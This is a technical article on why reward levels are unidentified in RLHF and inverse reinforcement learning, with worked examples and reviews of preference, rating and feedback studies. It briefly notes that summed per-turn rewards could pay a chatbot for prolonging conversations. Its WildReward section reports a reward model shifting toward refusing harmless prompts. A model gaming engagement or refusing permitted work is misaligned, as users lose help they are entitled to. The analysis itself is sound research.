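RLHF usually treats each chatbot response as a separate one-step task, even though a response affects what the user types next. Knox and colleagues call this hard to justify if the scores are rewards, since rewards are meant to accumulate over a conversation. If the scores are advantages, the procedure is correct, because advantages already include the effect on later turns. Developers can't tell which reading is right from comparisons of single responses, and under the summed-reward model these comparisons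 contain no information about γ. If a developer instead added up scores over a whole conversation, the constants would matter again. For example, adding a point to every turn's score would reward a chatbot for keeping the user talking.

### Potential shaping

Some changes to the reward are harmless even in long sequences. Let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well, and choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, that is zero wherever an episode has ended. Potential shaping replaces the reward with

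r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over n steps, the potentials of the states in between cancel. The step into a state adds its potential and the step out subtracts it, with matching discounts, so the total changes by

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The first term vanishes for a complete trajectory, which either ends or continues forever. The total therefore changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies from any starting state stays the same.

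Shaping can make the doors' rewards sum to zero while preserving the difference between the best totals. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 9.5 in room X, 0.5 in room Y and 5 at the start. The rooms' rewards become (0.5, −0.5), as before, but the doors' rewards become 0 + 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 and 0 + 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. The best totals are then 5 and −4, which are 9 points apart, as they were under the original rewards. The earlier normalisation failed because it lowered the rewards in room X by 9.5 without adding anything to the reward for going there.

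The ambiguity for single prompts is a special case of potential shaping. The episode ends after one response, and the potential is zero at the end, so shaping changes the reward by −Φ(s), which is the prompt-dependent shift c(s).

### What comparisons of trajectories determine

Skalse and colleagues work out what remains free under several kinds of data, assuming logistic noise and unlimited samples. For comparisons of complete trajectories, including ones with different starting states, the answer is potential shaping with the same potential k at every initial state. (Rewards on transitions that the agent can never reach are free as well.)

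Comparing every trajectory with one reference trajectory determines all the totals up to a single constant, k. If two reward functions have totals that differ by k, the gap between their totals from any reachable state s onwards is the same for every continuation, because every continuation can follow the same opening moves. This gap is Φ(s). If annotators compared only trajectories with the same starting state, each starting state would have its own k, as each prompt does in RLHF.

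The second theorem shows that preferences between trajectory fragments of any length, including empty ones, fully determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. The log-odds that annotators prefer the step are proportional to its reward, so at the standard noise level, if they prefer the empty fragment 73.1% of the time, the step's reward is −1. This is an unusual question to ask people, because deciding whether a step is better or worse than no step already requires a judgment about its absolute level.

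These results may seem to contradict Knox and colleagues, who found a constant that preferences leave free. The difference lies in which segments annotators compare, as the exit task shows:

| Comparison | Gap at −1 per step | Gap at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps inside, against three other steps inside | 0 | 0 |
| Exit on the first of three steps, against three steps inside | 2 | −2 |
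| Complete trajectory of 3 steps, against one of 10 | 7 | −7 |
| One step, against an empty fragment | −1 | 1 |

Only the first comparison is unaffected by the shift, and a dataset with equal-length segments and no early exits contains only comparisons of that kind. The other rows all compare different numbers of steps before the exit, and they all assign zero reward to nothing happening or to time after the exit. Knox and colleagues note that their own repair and the analysis by Skalse and colleagues assume the same zero-reward end state. Skalse and colleagues list limits on segment length as an open problem.

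The theorem on complete trajectories allows a constant c to be added to the reward at every step in tasks that never end. This is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, and it changes every return by the same amount because all trajectories are infinitely long. It is not allowed for nonzero c if the task has a terminal state, because the potential must be zero there.

### Learning from observed choices

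Researchers can also infer rewards from what an agent does, without asking anyone for comparisons. Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice, and machine-learning researchers call theirs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The first adds Gumbel noise to the reward of each option, while the second gives the agent a bonus for randomising. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with matching noise and bonus, the two give identical choice probabilities:

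π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)), with

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)).

Choices of this kind are called soft-optimal. They look like Bradley–Terry choices, except that Q, which includes the future, has taken the place of r. Observing them determines the differences in Q within each state, so Q(s,a) + c(s) fits equally well. Adding c(s) to every Q in a state also adds c(s) to V(s), and solving for the reward gives

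r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)].

This is potential shaping with Φ = −c, averaged over the next state. Conversely, if two rewards produce the same choices, their Q-functions differ by some c(s), so the rewards must differ by c(s) − γE[c(s′)]. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

An anchor fixes c here too, but it takes more than subtraction. If action a₀ has zero reward in every state, the equations above reduce to

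V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀|s).

With γ below 1 and known transition probabilities, this has exactly one bounded solution. The analyst can then work out Q from the choice probabilities, and the reward from Q. Changing the anchor in one state therefore changes the rewards of actions that lead to it, just as the potentials changed the rewards for the doors.

If the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same, many uses of the reward don't need an anchor. The shift changes every policy's total reward from state s by c(s), so the difference between two policies' totals stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves this and points out that log π(a|s), taken directly from the observed choices, is a good enough reward for comparing policies.

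### Predicting behaviour after a change

Economists often want to know how people would behave under a new policy or in a new environment. Such a prediction is called a counterfactual. For the doors, suppose an analyst has observed soft-optimal choices with γ = 1 and knows where each door leads. The table uses three rewards that fit those choices equally well. The first is the true one. The second is the shaped zero-sum reward, with 4.5 and −4.5 for the doors. The third sets the reward to zero for the 10-point option in X, the 0-point option in Y and the second door, which gives the first door a reward of 10. The entries show how much Q favours the first door:

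| Change | True reward | Zero-sum | Mixed anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The second door earns an extra 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Room X loses its 10-point option | 7.69 | 7.69 | 7.69 |
| γ falls from 1 to 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| The doors swap rooms | −9 | 9 | 11 |

The predictions agree in the first three rows because the rewards still differ by the same shaping term, and the dynamics that make it harmless haven't changed. In the last row, the true reward implies that the agent will choose the second door 99.99% of the time, while the zero-sum reward implies the same for the first door. They disagree because zero-sum normalisation has moved part of the value of room X into the reward for the first door, and that value stays there even when the door leads to room Y.

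econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, from the documentation of a software library for these models, gives the general reason. If the transition probabilities change, the correction that would leave behaviour unchanged becomes c(s) − γE[c(s′)] under the new probabilities. The fitted reward still contains the average under the old ones.

A reward that the data don't identify can still support some predictions, as Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) stress in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*. But Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues say in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the data give a single answer for only a narrow set of counterfactuals, and they study how much an analyst can still learn about the rest.

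Rewards that depend on the next state add a second problem. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, with rewards of 4 and 0. Rewards of 100 and −96 have the same average of 2, so they produce the same choices. If the first outcome's probability rises to 60%, the averages become 2.4 and 21.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that when choices are the only data, the average reward could take any value wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

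Comparisons of complete trajectories avoid this problem because annotators see which outcome occurred. The remaining ambiguity is potential shaping on individual transitions, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which adjusts automatically when the probabilities change. The learned reward therefore still gives the correct optimal policy after a change in dynamics if γ stays the same and the old data covered every transition that the new environment allows. The swapped doors fail the second condition because the old data never included the first door leading to room Y.

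For choice data, as for comparisons, an anchor gives the correct reward levels only if the analyst knows its true reward. If the analyst set the worse options in the two rooms to their correct values of 9 and 0, and the second door to 0, every prediction in the table would match the first column. But econirl warns that a reward estimated with a wrong anchor fits the observed behaviour perfectly and can still mispredict what the agent does after a change.

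## What further data would identify the constant?

To learn c(s) from data, an analyst needs observations whose probability depends on c(s). Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't meet this condition, so they can't identify an anchor's true reward. Normalising the rewards or penalising the sum of each pair's rewards doesn't add any such observations.

This example reuses prompts A and B, with A's rewards at (2, 1, 0) and three candidates for B's. The table gives the probability that an annotator answers yes to each of four questions. We assume that a response is acceptable if its reward plus random noise exceeds 0.5, and that annotators call two responses equally good when the noisy difference between their rewards is less than 0.5 in either direction.

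| Question | B at −3, −4, −5 (true) | B at 2, 1, 0 | B at 7, 6, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is B's best response better than B's middle one? | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Are B's best and middle responses equally good? | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Is A's worst response a better answer than B's best? | 0.953 | 0.119 | 0.001 |
| Is B's best response acceptable? | 0.029 | 0.818 | 0.998 |

"Both good" and "both bad" labels would help identify the constant, because they compare the responses with a standard outside the pair. "Equally good" labels don't help, because two excellent responses can tie as easily as two terrible ones. Labels such as "slightly better" and "clearly better" don't help either, because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards.

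### Comparisons between prompts

Suppose annotators judge whether response a to prompt A is a better answer than response b to prompt B, and choose a with probability σ(r(A,a) − r(B,b)). Shifting the two prompts' rewards by c(A) and c(B) changes this gap by c(A) − c(B), so these comparisons determine the difference between the two constants. In the example, annotators prefer A's worst response to B's best 95.3% of the time, so the gap between them is 3. If A's rewards are (2, 1, 0), B's best response has reward −3, and the gaps within B put the other two at −4 and −5. Adding the same constant, such as 10, to all six rewards still leaves every choice probability unchanged.

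The new edge joins two separate components of the comparison graph. If the responses to each of m prompts are already connected, m − 1 such edges can connect all the prompts, leaving one unknown constant for the whole dataset. This is enough to pick the best 30% of responses or track changes in average reward, but not to interpret a fixed threshold, take the minimum of several reward models, or plan in tasks where the agent decides when to stop.

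The choice of link affects precision. With 1,000 comparisons of A's worst response and B's best, the estimated offset between the prompts has a standard error of about 0.15. With 1,000 comparisons of A's best and B's worst, whose gap is 7, annotators would prefer B's response about once, and the standard error would be about 1.05. (Both figures treat the gaps within each prompt as known.)

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason, to get more accurate labels. Cross-prompt labels should contain fewer errors if annotators make fewer mistakes when the quality gap is large, and if responses to different prompts differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove this for a broad class of reward distributions in a longer version of the paper.

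For example, suppose the rewards of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and annotators pick the better response with probability σ(|gap|). They then label 72.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' average rewards also follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the figure for random cross-prompt pairs is 77.8%. (The paper lists these percentages against the variance of a single response's reward, but they match the variance of the gap, which is twice as large within a prompt.)

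In their experiments, Sun and colleagues used three language models, each with and without supervised fine-tuning, and two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The models produced two responses to each training prompt. An existing reward model, called the golden reward model, replaced the annotators and labelled 40,000 pairs of responses, with random errors added to the labels. In one condition both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, and in the other the responses were paired at random across prompts. Sun and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on each set of labels, used them to pick the best of 500 responses to test prompts, and scored the picks with the golden model. Over five random seeds, cross-prompt labels gave substantially larger improvements than same-prompt labels.

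Cross-prompt labels helped more when the same-prompt responses were similar. When Sun and colleagues built each same-prompt pair from the two middle-ranked of ten responses, training on those pairs often produced no useful reward model, and cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt labels helped little but did no evident harm. Random pairs had gaps about as small as those in the middle-ranked pairs.

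These results test only the ranking of responses to the same prompt. Offsets cancel in best-of-500 selection, so a reward model with badly wrong offsets could have done just as well. The random pairs also replaced the same-prompt pairs instead of adding to them. With only half as many comparisons as responses, most offsets would still be undetermined if each response had its own parameter. In this design, cross-prompt labels can determine offsets only through weights shared across responses. For example, they can determine a linear model's weight on a feature that depends only on the prompt, which same-prompt comparisons can't.

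### Can people compare answers to different questions?

The golden model scores every response, so it can always be used to label comparisons between responses to different prompts. But if it was trained only on same-prompt comparisons, that data did not determine its per-prompt offsets, and the new model learns these arbitrary offsets from the simulated labels.

Annotators comparing responses to different prompts, such as a recipe and a proof, need a standard for deciding which is better. They could judge how close each response comes to the best possible answer to its own prompt, or how much it helps the user. A perfect answer to a trivial question could rank above a mediocre answer to an important question by the first standard and below it by the second. Cross-prompt labels identify the offset under whichever standard the annotators applied, so the instructions have to specify one.

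Extra links between prompts offer a partial check. If A's worst response scores 3 above B's best, then A's middle response should score 4 above B's best and beat it 98.2% of the time. A clearly different rate would mean that annotators judge pairs from different prompts differently from pairs within a prompt, perhaps with more noise. But the check would not detect annotators who consistently used the wrong standard.

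Comparing similar prompts is probably easier, and Sun and colleagues cite a training method, RPO, that compares responses to similar as well as identical questions. A chain of similar prompts can connect very different ones, but error accumulates along the chain, so many short routes between prompts are better than one long one. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.15, the offset between the ends of a 100-link chain has a standard error of 1.5.

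### Known rewards and outside options

Suppose an analyst knows from some other source that action a₀ has reward κ(s) in state s. The comparisons then give every other reward:

r(s,a) = κ(s) + log(P(a beats a₀) / P(a₀ beats a)).

If B's worst response has a known reward of −5 and the best beats it 88.1% of the time, which is log-odds of 2, the best has a reward of −5 + 2 = −3. An error in the known reward, κ(s), shifts all the rewards in the state by the same amount. The known reward must be in the same units as the log-odds. If κ(s) is in dollars, the analyst needs a second known reward to convert between the two.

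Where no such reward is available, annotators can choose between the responses and an outside option. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let them reject every response on offer. Their model gives rejection a reward C(s), the annotators' threshold for that prompt, and defines R(s,a) = r(s,a) − C(s). When annotators see J responses,

P(choose aᵢ) = exp(R(s,aᵢ)) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(R(s,aⱼ))), and P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(R(s,aⱼ))).

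Dividing the probability of choosing aᵢ by the probability of rejecting every response, then taking the log, gives R(s,aᵢ). Adding a constant to every R would change the rejection rate, because the 1 in the denominator of both probabilities stays fixed. If the threshold is 0.5 for both prompts, annotators who see all three responses to a prompt reject all of them 12.9% of the time for prompt A and 95.7% of the time for prompt B.

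But these data identify only r − C, not r. If annotators expect less on prompt B and use a threshold of −4.5 there, the rejection rate is 12.9% for both prompts, and both prompts get the scores (1.5, 0.5, −0.5). Rho and Lee assume that thresholds do vary, since a factual question leaves less room for error than a creative one. The scores then measure acceptability in context, which is the right quantity for deciding whether to show an answer, but they don't recover the five-point reward difference between A and B.

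In the comparison graph, rejection is an extra node. If rejection has the same reward for every prompt, one node links all the prompts and a single free constant remains. If its reward varies by prompt, each prompt has its own rejection node and the number of free constants doesn't fall. Rejection data can't distinguish between these cases, but cross-prompt comparisons could.

The zero point also depends on how the analyst handles the rejections. Dropping half of them at random doubles the odds of every response against rejection, which raises every score by log 2, or 0.69, without changing the gaps between scores. Rho and Lee therefore warn against rebalancing the data. They note that HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of comparisons, includes a "neither response is valid" label, but that its makers used it only to exclude samples, which discarded information about level.

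Another weakness is that the model assumes independent noise for each option. If a response has R = −2, the model predicts that annotators will reject it 88.1% of the time when it is shown alone, but will reject both copies only 78.7% of the time when it is shown twice. Real annotators would presumably reject both copies or neither. Rho and Lee accept the assumption as an approximation, but it could make the estimated zero depend on how many similar responses annotators see.

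Rho and Lee tested the method in a simulation, where a small language model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier with added noise played the annotator. The outside option scored zero for every prompt, so the simulation didn't cover varying thresholds. Even when zero is meaningful, best-of-n selection needs a higher cutoff. If 5% of the responses to a hard prompt score above zero, the best of 32 does so 81% of the time, often because of an error in the reward model. With a cutoff of zero, the number of unacceptable responses that passed rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. Rho and Lee raised the cutoff with the number of samples, to 0.75 at 32, and allowed the system to return nothing. That cut the count to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

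### Two thresholds for mean and spread

A single acceptability threshold fixes the level if the amount of noise is known. If each response has its own noise, one threshold isn't enough. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, model people's judgments of a response as a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, as in Thurstone's general model. They then add two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, which record whether the response reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. The probability of a yes is

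qₖ = Φ((r − τₖ)/s), for k = 1, 2.

Writing zₖ for the inverse normal of qₖ turns this into two linear equations, r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting one from the other eliminates r:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and then r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds at −1 and 1, three responses might give:

| Reaches −1 | Reaches 1 | Mean r | Spread s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 50.0% | 1 | 2 |
| 69.1% | 30.9% | 0 | 2 |
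| 97.7% | 2.3% | 0 | 0.5 |

A single threshold at zero couldn't separate the last two responses, since each would reach it half the time. Two thresholds give little information about s if they are very close together, because the answers are nearly the same, or if they are extreme, because the answers are almost all yes or all no.

The solution applies to each response separately, so it removes the free constant for every prompt and any free scale. It assumes that the thresholds mean the same thing on every prompt. The numbers assigned to the thresholds are still a convention. Changing them from −1 and 1 to 4 and 6 would add 5 to every mean and leave the spreads unchanged. The labels identify a response's position relative to the two thresholds, which doesn't depend on the numbers chosen.

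In a simulation with 10,000 training examples and 20 random seeds, the two-anchor model recovered both the means and the spreads, while a model with the same structure but only preference labels did not. The two-anchor model kept an advantage even when Fang and colleagues corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels. However, under their formula, the true reward averages exactly zero over the responses to every prompt, so the simulation had no differences in level between prompts to recover.

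Fang and colleagues tested on real text using four datasets with several preference labels per pair. None had the threshold labels they needed, so they took scores from the existing reward model Skywork or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses to a prompt. The ranges cover the three sources of anchor labels.

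| Training data | Model size | Bradley–Terry | Mean and spread, no anchors | Two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 3B | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

The anchors raised RewardBench scores most on MultiPref and made little difference on HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM. The three anchor sources score between 81.7% and 93.1% on RewardBench, so some of the gain probably comes from copying a stronger judge. A fairer control would also train the baseline on ordinary comparisons labelled by the same judge. RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt, so it can't show whether the reward levels are right.

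The spread also depends on the source of the anchor labels. A reward model gives a response the same score every time, and the DeepSeek judges ran at temperature zero, which makes their answers nearly repeatable. So for any one response, q₁ and q₂ are close to 0 or 1, and the formula for s breaks down. The network can still learn intermediate probabilities by pooling similar responses, but these reflect how hard the judge's score is to predict rather than how much people disagree. Labels from several people per response would match the theory better.

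### Ratings and their zero points

Ratings on a scale provide more thresholds, but people use scales differently. Suppose rater u gives response a the rating

h = r(s,a) + αᵤ + noise,

where αᵤ is the rater's leniency. If one team rates every medical prompt and another rates every coding prompt, the difference between the two topics' average ratings mixes response quality with the leniency of the teams, and collecting more ratings from the same teams doesn't help. If one person rates responses to both topics, αᵤ cancels from the difference between their ratings. That rater then links the topics, much as a cross-prompt comparison would. The overall level still depends on how lenient an average rater is.

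Random assignment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If raters' leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a prompt's average rating is typically off by about 0.5 with one rater and 0.25 with four. Raters may also differ in how much of the scale they use. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, annotators rated questions from 1 to 5, and over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5. Such ratings are much like yes-or-no labels and give little information about how much better one item is than another.

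No arrangement of raters helps identify the constant if they all adjust their standards to the prompt. A rater who gives a weak answer 4 out of 5 because the question was hard is reporting r − C, as with the outside option. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found almost no rating differences between prompts in HelpSteer2. This could mean that the prompts have equally good responses or that the raters adjusted their standards to each prompt, and the ratings alone don't show which.

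Users' reactions are another source of absolute labels. *WildReward* describes a dataset of 186,000 chatbot responses, each labelled by a language model that read the user's next message and assigned one of four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model estimates the probabilities that the level exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and its score is 1 plus their sum, which is the expected level. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Adding a constant to the model's outputs changes the predicted probabilities, so the labels constrain that constant.

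These labels constrain the level only for users who reacted. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The dataset leaves out most of the neutral cases. If satisfied users tend to move on to their next question, leaving those cases out is like dropping labels from an outside option, and it could lower the scores of prompts that chatbots usually answer well.

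Users' standards may also differ from the developer's. People often complain when a model rightly refuses a request, and the pipeline corrected about 572 labels of this kind. With these corrections, the smaller reward model preferred the refusal on 90.4% of test prompts where refusing was right, up from 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on harmless prompts, where it should prefer the helpful answer, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

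To test scores across prompts, the researchers measured how often a response with positive feedback scored above one with negative feedback among 948 held-out responses. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on comparisons. Unlike the accuracy benchmarks, this test depends on the offsets. However, the same pipeline produced the training and test labels, and the rival models had learned from different data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of absolute labels. The HelpSteer experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski is better evidence on that effect because it changed only the target for each prompt's average.
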